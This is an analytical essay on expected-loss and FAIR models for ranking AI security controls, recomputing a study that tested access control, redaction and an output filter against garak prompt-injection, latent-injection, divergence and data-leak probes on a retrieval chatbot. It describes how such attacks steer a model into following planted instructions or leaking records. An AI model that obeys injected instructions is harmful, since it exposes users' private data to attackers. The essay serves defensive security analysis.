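# Expected-loss models for choosing AI security controls, and how far their rankings depend on uncertain inputs

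## How an expected-loss model ranks security controls

An expected-loss model estimates how much a given kind of harmful event will cost an organisation in an average year, and how much of that cost a protective measure, or control, would remove. Examples of controls include a restriction on who can open a database, a filter on an AI system's output, and a rehearsed plan for responding to a leak. No organisation can afford every control, so the main use of these models is to rank controls.

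Expected-loss modeling dates from the era of punched cards. Companies and consultants now apply it to AI systems, which have weaknesses that older software lacked. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an AI model's input, such as an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. Nobody has decades of records on how often such attacks happen or what they cost. Whether a ranking based on such thin evidence can guide spending depends a good deal on how the method produces it.

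### Annual loss expectancy

The core is one multiplication:

expected loss per year = loss events per year × cost of one loss event

A theft that happens once in five years and costs $50,000 has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Security textbooks call this the annual loss expectancy. One textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, also calculates the cost of an incident from the value of the asset and the share of that value the incident destroys.

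An early official version of the model appears in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), written for US federal computer centres. In its worked example, a power failure that causes a one-hour delay has a yearly probability of 0.75 and costs $3,000; a four-hour delay, 0.31 and $21,000; an eight-hour delay, 0.10 and $67,000; and a day-long delay, 0.09 and $260,000. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding the results gives an expected loss of $38,860 a year. The day-long delay is the least likely but accounts for $23,400 of the total, about 60%. When rare, very large losses make up much of the average, the losses have a heavy tail, and an error in the smallest probability distorts the total most.

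The Bureau's rule was therefore to buy a control only if it costs less per year than the expected loss it removes. Five years later, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) let analysts round every estimate to a scale on which each step is ten times the last. On this scale, an event might cost $10,000 or $100,000, and happen once in three years or once in a hundred days, with no values in between. The Bureau thought accuracy within a factor of ten was sufficient in most cases, and expected analysts to refine particular figures later if the choice of controls required it. That accuracy seems sufficient for finding the exposures that are much larger than all others, but it is far too coarse for choosing between two controls of similar worth.

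### The FAIR decomposition

The number of loss events per year is hard to estimate directly because it depends on both how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the most common framework for this kind of analysis, separates the two. The FAIR Institute, the membership body that maintains the standard, gives the current definitions in *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025).

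On the frequency side, FAIR multiplies the attempt rate (the standard's term is "threat event frequency") by susceptibility, the probability that an attempt turns into a loss. On the cost side, it separates primary loss, which follows directly from the event, from secondary loss, which comes from the reactions of customers, regulators, investors and other outsiders. Secondary loss has its own probability, since many incidents provoke no reaction at all. Put together:

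expected loss = attempt rate × susceptibility × (primary loss + chance of secondary loss × size of secondary loss)

In this invented example, an AI assistant reads a company's incoming email and can forward files. Attackers try 200 prompt injections a year and 2% succeed, causing four loss events. Each event costs $5,000 to investigate and clean up. One in four also costs another $80,000 in claims and lost customers, so the average secondary loss per event is $20,000. Four events at $25,000 each give an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

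A control reduces expected loss by lowering one of these factors. A filter that stops half of the successful injections cuts susceptibility to 1% and expected annual loss by $50,000. A response plan doesn't change the number of events, but it cuts the chance of a secondary loss from 25% to 10%. This lowers the average cost of an event to $13,000 and expected annual loss by $48,000. Buying both saves $74,000 rather than the $98,000 sum of their separate savings, because the filter leaves only two events a year whose cost the plan can reduce. A control's value therefore depends on which others are already in place, and ranking each control on its own overstates what they would achieve together.

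FAIR can break attempt rate and susceptibility down further. Attempt rate splits into how often an attacker comes into contact with the system and the probability that the attacker then acts. For a rational attacker, that probability depends on the expected gain, the effort and the risk of getting caught. Susceptibility splits into the attackers' capability and the controls' "resistance strength", both on a percentile scale. A control with a strength between 70% and 90% should repel every attacker below the 70th percentile and fail against every attacker above the 90th. The FAIR Institute concedes that these measurements are abstract, not empirical, and lets analysts stop at whichever layer they have data for. Stopping at susceptibility will often make sense for AI systems, because testers can attack a system and count how many attempts succeed. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with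 FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes a FAIR conference session on generative AI in which the speakers concentrated on susceptibility when they analysed the disclosure of confidential information, and tied it to the strength of the controls.

Controls can also reduce expected loss in ways other than lowering susceptibility. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025), which lists prompt injection and training-data poisoning among its initial attack methods, groups controls by whether they prevent, detect or respond to a loss event. Detection and response help mostly by reducing the loss from each event, so an analyst who looks only at blocked attacks will undervalue them.

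### Ranges and simulated years

None of the figures for the email assistant would be known exactly. An analyst might consider 50 to 350 attacks a year plausible, with secondary losses of $20,000 to $300,000. Under the FAIR standard, analysts should show this uncertainty in both inputs and outputs, usually as ranges or probability distributions, but they can choose which distribution to use. The Open Group, which publishes a parallel standard called Open FAIR, used to have analysts state separately how confident they were in their most likely value. It has dropped that parameter, and analysts now express their confidence through their choice of distribution.

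Monte Carlo simulation turns the input ranges into a distribution of annual losses. A computer draws a random value from each input distribution, simulates a year with those values, and records the total loss, then repeats this thousands of times. The average across all the simulated years is the expected loss. The analyst can also calculate the share of years in which losses exceeded any given dollar amount. Plotting that share against the amount gives the loss exceedance curve. The FAIR Institute's sample finding of "a 50% probability" of a loss above $100,000 in the next twelve months is one point on such a curve.

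If the email assistant's loss events occur independently at an average of four a year, losses exceed $80,000 in about 63% of years, $160,000 in 26%, and $240,000 in 8%. This spread comes entirely from chance, because the calculation assumes the analyst knows every rate and cost exactly.

Not knowing the true attempt rate adds a different kind of spread to the possible losses. Suppose the rate is either 50 or 350 attempts a year, and the analyst thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 200 attempts and the expected loss is still $100,000, but the chance of losing more than $240,000 in a year rises from 8% to 13%. That 13% is the average of about 0.2% if the low rate is correct and 26% if the high rate is. A few months of counting attacks would show the analyst which rate is correct, but no amount of counting would predict which year will be unlucky. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial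 Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, uses the standard terms, aleatoric uncertainty for inherent randomness and epistemic uncertainty for lack of knowledge.

A ranking by expected loss depends only on averages, so random variation in losses doesn't change which control comes first. But the averages are estimates, and errors in them can change the order. A simple, practical sensitivity analysis is to draw many sets of rates and costs, rank the controls for each set, and count how often each control comes first.

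### Return on control and net benefit

Analysts compare the loss a control removes with its cost in two ways. Return on control divides the one by the other. Net benefit subtracts the cost from the loss removed. It is tempting to think that they must agree about which control is better, and they often do, but the National Bureau of Standards printed a case in 1979 where they part ways. Adding up its figures for two controls gives this:

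| | Control A | Control B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost per year | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| Expected loss removed per year | $34,000 | $42,000 |
| Return on control | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Net benefit | $24,000 | $25,000 |

A wins per dollar and B wins on net benefit. Choosing B over A means spending another $7,000 to remove another $8,000 of loss. That is worth doing if the money would otherwise sit idle, and a poor use of it if some third control could remove $20,000 for the same sum. So return on control suits a tight budget spread over many small purchases, and net benefit suits a choice between alternatives when money is not the constraint. (Buying both is a further option. The 1974 guidelines contain the same table, and there the National Bureau of Standards puts the combined net benefit at $29,000, well short of the $49,000 that simple addition would give, mainly because A and B do the same job against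 the largest threat and the second purchase adds nothing there.)

The two measures also react differently to errors in the inputs. An analyst might overestimate every loss by the same proportion, perhaps because attacks are rarer than expected. If true losses are half the estimates, A's return falls to 1.7 and B's to about 1.2, so A still ranks first. Net benefit falls to $7,000 for A and $4,000 for B, which reverses the order on that measure. That reversal happens whenever true losses are more than 12.5% below the estimates, so estimates that meet only the Bureau's tolerance of a factor of ten could not settle this choice on net benefit. The ranking by return does not change under any error that scales all losses equally.

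### FAIR-AIR and the coloured grid

The FAIR Institute has adapted its method to AI under the name FAIR-AIR. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, by Jacqueline Lebo of the software company Safe Security, sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. Work out which sources of exposure apply. The playbook lists five: staff using generative AI without approval, building one's own foundation model, hosting on a language model, using a managed one, and active cyberattack.
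2. For each source, write loss scenarios that name a threat, an asset and an effect.
3. Put numbers on each scenario with FAIR, from internal or industry data.
4. Find what drives the largest risks. For cyberattacks it might be how often employees with access to sensitive data click on phishing links.
5. Compare the possible responses, using the estimates, the controls and the drivers.

The sample output for the third step is a 5% probability that, over the next year, employees will leak sensitive company information through a language model, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $250,000. A 50% chance of losing $500,000 has the same expected loss, but a company that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss should not treat the two risks as equivalent. This is one reason to look at the exceedance curve as well as the average. For AI bought from suppliers, the FAIR Institute's *Navigating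 the New Frontier* adds a sorting step, so that analysts spend most of their effort on providers of language models and AI security infrastructure and the least on assistants embedded in office software.

The usual alternative is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, whose cells are red, amber or green. FAIR enthusiasts criticize it harshly. Enríquez calls heat maps and symmetric matrices ineffective, and complains that managers without quantitative training are imposing them on AI engineers who already work with measured uncertainty. The basic complaint is that one cell can hold risks with very different expected losses. Suppose an amber cell covers every risk with a likelihood under 10% and an impact above $1 million. A 1% chance of losing $1.1 million belongs there, with an expected loss of $11,000. So does a 9% chance of losing $50 million, with an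 expected loss of $4.5 million, about 400 times as much. The grid also has no place for the cost of a control, so it can't be used to calculate a return or a net benefit.

The FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk. Are We Ready?* calls FAIR indispensable for deciding which AI risks to reduce first and where investment will add the most value. Safe Security's *A Practitioner's Perspective* warns that without quantitative methods, AI governance may come to look like a bureaucratic obstacle. These endorsements are not independent of one another, because Safe Security sells a platform that automates FAIR analysis, advises the Institute and employs the playbook's author. The criticism of the matrix doesn't depend on them, but it shows only that dollar estimates make a comparison possible, not that the comparison is correct.

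### Guesses that someone can correct

Sceptics say the model's results will mostly be wrong because the inputs are guesswork. The trade publication Risk.net collected their views from banks in *Modelling cyber risk*, written before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, described modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess". An unnamed risk manager objected that controls are only as good as their weakest link, which is a more specific criticism and, I think, a more damaging one for rankings.

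Anti-virus software stops protecting a computer when an employee switches it off to open an attachment. If a control's effectiveness depends on user behavior in this way, it has no fixed value to enter in the formula, and the input that determines the ranking is also the most uncertain.

Defenders of expected-loss models reply that people who buy controls are guessing anyway, and that others can check a guess if it is given as a range. If an analyst estimates 50 to 350 attacks a year and the logs show 2,000, everyone can see the mistake and correct it. A stricter test is possible over many estimates, since about nine in ten of the ranges an analyst gives with 90% confidence should contain the true value. Comparing inputs with outcomes in this way is called calibration, and analysts can't do it with an amber cell in a risk matrix.

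Revising estimates as data arrive works much better for frequent events than for rare ones. Ten years without a leak have a probability of about 60% if the yearly chance is 5%, and about 90% if it is 1%. A decade without a leak would therefore barely help an analyst tell the two rates apart, though the higher one implies five times the expected loss. Without data, a revision is just a second guess. In 1974 the National Bureau of Standards estimated fraud losses for three computing tasks at $100,000, $50,000 and $5,000 a year, found the figures improbable, and revised them to $10,000, $5,000 and $5,000. The total fell from $155,000 to $20,000 on judgement alone. The first task still ranked highest, but the second, previously estimated at ten times the third, was now level with it.

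The accuracy of a model's loss estimate does not determine whether it ranks controls correctly. In the email assistant example, assume that the filter and the response plan each cost $20,000 a year. If attackers try 2,000 times a year instead of 200, the expected loss is $1 million, ten times the analyst's estimate. The filter would remove $500,000 of that loss and the plan $480,000, so the filter still ranks first and the company still buys the right control. If the $100,000 estimate is exactly right but the filter stops only a fifth of successful injections, instead of the half the analyst assumed, the filter removes $20,000, which only covers its cost. The plan removes $48,000, so the analyst has recommended the wrong control despite estimating the total loss correctly.

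## Three controls for a chatbot that can retrieve private records

An analyst can measure a control's effectiveness by attacking a system with and without it and counting the successful attacks. In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025) tested three controls on one chatbot this way, then converted the counts into dollars. Restricting access to the chatbot's records had the highest return on control, at 9.83, followed by redacting the records at 5.97 and filtering the chatbot's output at 0.05.

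Moulton and colleagues report every count, loss range and result, so anyone can redo the arithmetic, and nearly all of it is right. But several inputs don't measure the quantities in the formula, and the smallest of the three returns is due to chance in the random draws.

### The chatbot, the attacks and the controls

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a document store for text that resembles the user's question and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. If no record is similar enough to the question, the model answers without any. Moulton and colleagues filled the store with 100,000 lines of synthetic names and social security numbers. Their language model was a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, which means DeepSeek trained it on the output of that much larger model.

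They attacked the chatbot with garak, an open-source tool that sends hostile prompts to a model and scores the replies automatically. There were five types of attack:

- **Leaked personal data.** A probe that the researchers wrote themselves tries to extract the private records.
- **Prompt injection.** The prompt orders the model to drop its task and print a particular string.
- **Latent injection.** A longer text, such as a résumé or a financial report, contains a similar order.
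- **Divergence.** The prompt asks for endless repetition of a word such as "poem". According to garak, the output can degrade until the model seems to replay its training data.
- **Attack generation.** A second model writes the hostile prompts. NVIDIA lists the goal as making the target "say something toxic".

The first control, attribute-based access control, normally checks attributes of the user and the request against a policy to decide whether to release a document. Moulton and colleagues simulated a refusal by making the private records unreachable. The second control, redaction, used Microsoft's Presidio, which finds names and other sensitive details in the retrieved text and replaces them before the text reaches the model. The third, an output filter, used NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which checks the finished answer against a policy file and substitutes a safe reply if the answer breaks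 a rule.

They ran each set of attacks once per configuration, with these numbers of successful attacks:

| Attack type | Trials | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaked personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
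| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### From counts to dollars

To turn a count into a probability, the study uses Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* of *n* attacks succeed, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that, before testing, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. This is useful when every attack fails, since 50 failed attacks don't prove that the 51st will fail. Moulton and colleagues call the estimate conservative, which is true for a control that stopped every attack. But for the unprotected chatbot, where all 50 attacks succeeded, the rule lowers the estimated chance of success from the observed 100% to 98%.

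When a control stops every attack in a test, the estimated remaining risk depends only on the number of attacks tried. Access control stopped all 50 attempts to get personal data and all 500 prompt injections, so the rule gives attack success probabilities of 1/52 (1.9%) and 1/502 (0.2%), respectively.

The trials were probably not independent either. By default garak sends each prompt five times, and every trial count in the study is a multiple of five. The 180 divergence trials look like 36 prompts sent five times each, and AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a run of the same probe on another model with 36 outputs. If the 50 attempts at personal data were also ten prompts sent five times each, and copies of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, then zero successes in 50 trials is closer to zero in ten. For zero in ten, Laplace's rule gives a success probability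 of 1/12, or about 8%.

Each attack type also has a triangular distribution of losses. The analyst names a lowest, a most likely and a highest loss, and the probability density rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely, then falls linearly to the highest. The average loss is the sum of the three values divided by three.

The row for leaked personal data shows how the pieces fit together:

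1. All 50 attacks succeed against the unprotected chatbot, so the success probability is 51/52, or 0.981.
2. The loss from a success lies between $5,000 and $500,000 and is most likely $50,000. The average is $185,000.
3. A simulated attack succeeds with probability 0.981. If it does, the computer draws a loss from the triangle, and if not, the loss is zero.
4. The average over 10,000 such draws is $181,223. Multiplying 51/52 by $185,000 directly gives $181,442.

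Access control and redaction each reduce the success probability to 1/52 and the exact expected loss to $3,558. The simulation gave $3,157 for one and $3,685 for the other, although their inputs were identical.

The full results, in dollars, are:

| Attack type | Lowest / most likely / highest loss | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaked personal data | 5,000 / 50,000 / 500,000 | 181,223 | 3,157 | 3,685 | 180,077 |
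| Prompt injection | 1,000 / 10,000 / 150,000 | 53,718 | 94 | 53,682 | 53,613 |
| Latent injection | 1,000 / 20,000 / 200,000 | 73,310 | 8,856 | 73,043 | 73,048 |
| Divergence | 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 | 2,863 | 3,021 | 2,807 | 2,894 |
| Attack generation | 500 / 5,000 / 100,000 | 2,598 | 3,838 | 1,208 | 2,624 |
| **Total expected loss** | | **313,712** | **18,966** | **134,425** | **312,256** |
| Loss removed | | | 294,746 | 179,287 | 1,456 |
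| Return on control | | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

Moulton and colleagues assigned all three controls the same cost, $30,000, so that differences in return would reflect only differences in risk. With equal costs, ranking the controls by return gives the same order as ranking them by loss removed or by net benefit. The study also set out to measure what the controls cost to implement, but assigning them all the same cost doesn't answer that question.

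The loss ranges are the weakest numbers in the table. For these, Moulton and colleagues cite IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024), which found an average cost of $4.88 million across breaches of 2,100 to 113,000 records. The highest losses in the five triangles add up to $960,000, so even the worst outcome in the model costs less than a fifth of IBM's average breach. Smaller losses may well suit a chatbot that leaks a few records at a time, but scaling a breach of thousands of records down to a single successful prompt takes judgement.

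More recent data would not settle the matter. IBM (2026) puts the average loss from security incidents involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, about 110 times the triangular distribution's average of $53,667. IBM's average covers incidents that organisations reported, whereas a successful prompt in a test may have no consequences.

### A loss per attack and a cost per year

The model does not account for how often attacks are attempted. It takes the probability that an attack succeeds from the test counts and the cost of a success from the triangular distributions. Moulton and colleagues describe the $313,000 baseline as a loss "per attack scenario" and the $30,000 cost of each control as "annualized", so dividing one by the other gives a yearly return only if the company faces exactly one attack of each type every year.

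At 200 rounds of attacks a year, the rate used in the earlier email assistant example, losses from this chatbot would be about $63 million a year. At one round every ten years, access control would recover slightly less than its cost, and redaction only about 60%. Changing a shared attempt rate scales all the returns equally, so their order stays the same. Real attack types occur at different rates, though, and giving each its own rate would change how much each row contributes to the ranking.

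### Charging twice for one leak

Expected losses can be added across related attack types if each row stands for a separate loss, but it's not clear that these rows do. The ranges come from the cost of data breaches, and the only sensitive data in this system are the names and social security numbers. If a prompt injection tricks the chatbot into revealing them, the company pays for one leak. But the model counts $53,718 for the injection and another $181,223 for the leak.

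The injection rows may represent some other harm, but the tests would then give little evidence of its size. garak describes the prompt-injection probes as attempts to make the language model repeat a given string, such as "hate-humans". A latent injection can succeed when the language model repeats a planted sentence, and garak's list of these sentences includes a claim that the Eiffel Tower burned down in 2029. If a chatbot prints this claim, strangers can give it instructions, which is a real weakness. But printing it does not cost the chatbot's owner $73,667, the average loss that the expected-loss model assigns to a successful latent injection.

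The two injection rows make up 40% of the baseline loss and determine which control ranks first. Access control and redaction have identical test results on leaked personal data. On the injection rows, access control removes another $118,078 of loss, while redaction removes only $303, which is all noise. That difference is slightly larger than the overall gap between the two controls. Access control's first-place ranking therefore depends on the claim that hiding private records stops prompt injections.

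### Why would hiding the records stop an injection?

There is no obvious reason why hiding the chatbot's store of records should stop prompt injections. The attacker's order is in the prompt, which the model receives whether or not it can retrieve any records. Hiding the store shouldn't remove latent injections either. Moulton and colleagues describe these as instructions inside retrieved context, but the template in garak puts both the surrounding document and the planted order in the test prompt, so neither needs to come from the store.

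In one passage, Moulton and colleagues write that access control denies or rewrites requests before they reach the model. Denying every request would explain why none of the 500 prompt injections succeeded, but it would also have stopped the divergence attacks. With access control in place, 146 of 180 divergence attacks succeeded, slightly more often than with no control.

The unprotected result is also odd. The walkthrough in garak's *Prompt injection* tries these probes on GPT-2, a much older model, and the most successful one works about one time in five. Here, all 500 attempts succeeded without protection, and none did once the records were out of reach. This suggests that the tool was measuring something other than whether the model follows injected instructions.

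The chatbot may have been echoing its input. Some models return the prompt along with the answer, so garak by default removes the prompt from the start of each reply. If the chatbot placed retrieved records ahead of the prompt and returned the whole text, the prompt would no longer be at the start and garak would fail to remove it. The detector would then find the attacker's string in every reply, regardless of what the model wrote. If the chatbot could not retrieve records, the prompt would be back at the start and garak would remove it.

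This would also explain why both kinds of injection succeeded every time under redaction and the output filter, since those two controls leave retrieval running. It is a conjecture, and zero successes would still be surprising from such a small model. Moulton and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check the explanation.

A better argument for access control is that it limits what a successful injection can do. An attacker may take over the chatbot completely and still find no records to steal. In FAIR terms, this reduces the loss magnitude but not the attack success rate. It would justify cutting the injection losses, or at least those from leaked data. But redaction has the same benefit, because an attacker who takes over a chatbot with redaction finds only masked records. The model gives access control almost full credit on the two injection rows and gives redaction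 none. Giving both controls the same credit, whether almost full or none, would remove nearly all of the difference between their returns.

Moulton and colleagues also tested access control in its most favourable case. They made the private records unreachable, which amounted to switching retrieval off for everyone because the store contained nothing else. A working policy grants some requests, and an authorised user who opens a document containing a planted instruction is exposed much as before. They didn't test whether a legitimate user could still get an answer, and the model has no term for the value of the answers the company loses.

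Without that term, shutting the chatbot down would rank as the best control. Every attack would fail, and applying Laplace's rule to the five rows of zeros would give an expected loss of about $5,400. At a cost of $30,000, the return would be 10.3, higher than for any of the three real controls. In most companies, including the term would count less against redaction, because redaction can leave the rest of a document readable. In this store, where each line holds a name and a social security number, redaction doesn't leave much to read either.

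### The filter's return is noise

The output filter left four of the five rows of test results unchanged. In the remaining row, divergence, successful attacks rose from 138 to 143, which raises the success probability from 139/182 to 144/182. With an average loss of $3,700 per success, the exact expected loss rises by $102. The filter's return, calculated from the study's own inputs, is therefore about −0.003, but Moulton and colleagues report that it saved $1,456.

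The saving comes from the random draws. An average of 10,000 draws usually differs slightly from the exact value, and the standard error measures the typical difference. Simulated losses from leaked personal data have a standard deviation of about $113,500. Dividing by 100, the square root of 10,000, gives a standard error of $1,135 for that row. The standard errors are about $450 for latent injection, $340 for prompt injection, $110 for attack generation and $25 for divergence. The square root of the sum of the five squared errors gives a standard error of about $1,270 for the total. The difference between two separately simulated totals has a standard error √2 times as large, or about $1,800.

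A saving of $1,456 is smaller than that. If someone reran both simulations with fresh draws, a saving at least this large would appear about one time in five, and slightly more than half the time the filter would seem to increase losses. The individual rows make the same point:

| Attack type | Change in successful attacks | Reported saving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaked personal data | 0 | $1,146 |
| Latent injection | 0 | $262 |
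| Prompt injection | 0 | $105 |
| Attack generation | 0 | −$26 |
| Divergence | +5 | −$31 |

The rows in which nothing changed contribute $1,487, which is more than the reported saving. Even the five extra divergence successes are within ordinary random variation, because the number of successes in a single run of 180 independent attempts at this rate has a standard deviation of between five and six.

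Moulton and colleagues write that they used the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws, in every scenario. If the program had restarted that sequence for each row, rows with identical inputs would match to the dollar. Most likely, it set the seed once and kept drawing. That lets others reproduce the whole study but leaves random noise in the comparisons between configurations.

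These averages can be calculated exactly, without a simulation, by multiplying each success probability by the mean of its triangular distribution. Only the loss exceedance curves need the random draws. The exact returns are 9.81 for access control and 5.97 for redaction, so simulation noise, which accounts for the filter's entire return, barely affects the other two.

The exact result still ranks the filter last, but it applies to only one policy file. All 50 attempts to get personal data got past the filter, which suggests that the file had no rule blocking anything formatted like a social security number, one of the simplest rules an output filter can have. Moulton and colleagues acknowledge that tuning or broader policies might help. They also suggest that controls acting only on the finished response may be less effective against these attacks, but their only evidence is this one configuration.

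## The chatbot ranking recomputed with uncertain inputs

Without random draws, the chatbot study's inputs give an expected loss reduction of $294,444 for access control and $179,187 for redaction, a ratio of 1.64. The output filter does not reduce expected loss, so only the order of the first two is uncertain. Both totals assume one attack of each type per year and use loss ranges that Moulton and colleagues took from IBM's breach-cost report. The returns also depend on the $30,000 price they assigned to each control. Changing these assumptions greatly alters some conclusions and leaves others unchanged. Except for findings attributed to a named source, the results below are new calculations from the study's published numbers, which Moulton and colleagues did not report.

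### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of one input at which the decision changes if every other input stays fixed. The UK Treasury calls this a "switching value", and Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* gives two official definitions. The 2018 definition covers both a switch to a different option and a proposal's failure to receive funding, while the 2020 definition covers only the value at which the proposal is no longer worth doing. A company choosing security controls must decide which control to put first and whether to buy any, and the break-even values for these two decisions can be far apart.

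For the order of the two controls on return, the values are:

| Input | Study's value | Value at which the two returns are equal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of access control | $30,000 | $49,300 |
| Cost of redaction | $30,000 | $18,300 |
| Leak attempts that succeed despite access control | 1.9% | 64% |
| Losses from both kinds of injection | 100% | 2.3% |
| Losses from leaked personal data | 100% | none |
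| Attempt rate, all attacks together | 1 a year | none |

Access control keeps its lead on return until it costs 1.64 times as much as redaction. That margin is small given that Moulton and colleagues assumed equal costs rather than measuring them. Presidio, the redaction tool, is free software that runs on whatever text the store returns, while an access policy needs someone to decide who may read what and to keep the rules current. Access control could plausibly cost twice as much as redaction.

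Access control has the higher net benefit as long as it costs less than $115,257 more than redaction, a gap nearly four times the assumed price of either control. If access control costs $50,000 and redaction $30,000, redaction has the higher return (5.97 against 5.89), but access control has the higher net benefit ($244,444 against $149,187). A company that will buy only one of them should choose by net benefit here, unless it could spend the extra $20,000 on something else that removes more than $115,257 of loss. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), the department does not simply rank projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios when it allocates funding.

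The model multiplies losses, attempt rates and the control's effect, so the 2.3% break-even value for injections applies to any of them. Access control would still lead if attackers tried one injection of each kind for every 40 attempts to leak data, or if it achieved only 3% of the reduction in injections that the test found. But that reduction may be an artefact of how the testing tool reads the chatbot's replies, in which case the true reduction is zero. A break-even value shows how wrong an input would have to be to change the ranking, but not how likely such an error is. At zero, redaction leads by $2,768. The two controls are in effect tied, because nearly all of that lead comes from attack generation, where two of 25 attacks succeeded under access control and none under redaction.

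Leaked personal data accounts for 58% of the chatbot's expected loss, but if the two controls cost the same, changing the estimated loss per leak cannot change their ranking. Both controls stopped every leak in the test, so a larger loss per leak increases the benefit of each by the same amount.

### Errors common to both controls

An error in the overall attempt rate doesn't change how the controls rank on return, but it can change whether either is worth buying. Access control covers its $30,000 cost if attackers try each type of attack at least 0.102 times a year, or about once in ten years. Redaction covers its cost at 0.167 times a year, or about once in six years. If the true rate is between the two, the company should buy access control but would lose money on redaction. Errors in the assumed losses work the same way, and access control no longer covers its cost if all true losses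 are below about 10% of those assumed.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026) derives a break-even frequency of this kind for security teams that hand work to a language model. When a breach costs $10.22 million, full automation with a high-accuracy model pays off only if the team has breaches less often than about once every seven years.

When prices differ, an error shared by both controls' estimates can also reverse their order on net benefit, as it did for the National Bureau of Standards' two controls, but the reversal may be trivial. If access control costs $50,000 and redaction $30,000, redaction has the higher net benefit once the rate falls below 0.174 attacks of each type a year. Redaction's net benefit is only about $1,100 at that rate and falls to zero at 0.167, below which the company should buy neither. Between those two rates, choosing access control instead of redaction would cost the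 company at most about $700 a year.

### Moving one input at a time

All the figures so far come from changing one input while holding the rest fixed, which analysts call one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. They often plot the results as a tornado diagram, a stack of bars that show how far the output moves between a low and a high value of each input. The method is popular because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed, which makes the results easy to interpret.

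Checking inputs one at a time can also make a purchase look safer than it is. At the study's values, the net benefit of access control is $264,444. It falls to $43,611 if attacks come once every four years instead of every year, or if the losses alone are a quarter of the assumed size. An analyst who checked the two inputs separately would conclude that the purchase is safe. But if both inputs are four times too high, access control removes only $18,403 of loss and leaves the company $11,597 worse off.

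This happens because the model multiplies attempts by losses. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) make the same point about multiplying price by quantity in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*. They reviewed 131 papers on real options models, which value the ability to delay or change an investment. Two thirds of the papers varied one input at a time, and only four varied all the inputs together. The search covered only papers that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so practice in the whole field is presumably worse.

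One-at-a-time analysis covers a smaller share of the possible input combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture these combinations as a cube with one dimension per input. Moving each input alone from the centre reaches only points within a sphere inside the cube, so it misses the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. The sphere fills about half the cube with three inputs, but a quarter of one percent with ten. Saltelli and colleagues accept the method only for models proven to be linear. They also suspect it is popular partly because a full analysis might give a range from large losses to large gains, which is awkward for whoever commissioned the study.

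Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, usually in a Monte Carlo simulation, and then works out which of them mattered. The second step is essential because the simulation alone, which Saltelli and colleagues call uncertainty analysis, shows how uncertain the output is but not where the uncertainty comes from.

### How often access control comes first

The most direct global result for a ranking is the share of draws in which each control comes first. In *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024), the rank acceptability index is how often an option takes a given place, and the pairwise winning index is how often one option beats another. Here the two indices are equal for first place because the output filter never ranks first.

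Suppose the analyst thinks each control costs about $30,000 but could be wrong by a factor of two either way, so that 90% of the probability lies between $15,000 and $60,000. A lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, fits this description. The calculation needs no simulation:

1. The logarithm of each cost has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.421, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre.
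2. If the two costs are independent, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard deviation √2 times as large, 0.596.
3. Access control leads on return as long as it costs less than 1.643 times as much as redaction. The logarithm of 1.643 is 0.497, which is 0.83 standard deviations above the centre.
4. A normal variable falls below that point about 80% of the time.

With costs uncertain by a factor of two, access control ranks first on return in about 80% of draws. The share falls to 70% at a factor of three and 60% at a factor of ten, which the National Bureau of Standards considered accurate enough in 1979. On net benefit, access control ranks first in more than 99.9% of draws at a factor of two, because the costs almost never differ by the $115,257 needed to change the order.

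An analyst could truthfully call this ranking almost certain or only 80% likely, depending on how widely the inputs are varied. If the chatbot's two costs varied by no more than 25%, with all values equally likely, access control would lose its lead on return in fewer than one draw in 2,000. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) also used a 25% limit. It varied every coefficient of a simulation in 300 draws, and the same scenarios, out of four sets of controls, ranked best and worst in every draw.

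The limited number of test trials adds very little uncertainty to the ranking. If the true success rates vary as much as Laplace's rule allows after that many trials, the $115,257 gap between the controls has a standard deviation of about $6,000. Even if the effective number of trials were a fifth of the count, because the tool repeated each prompt, the gap would still be many times its standard deviation.

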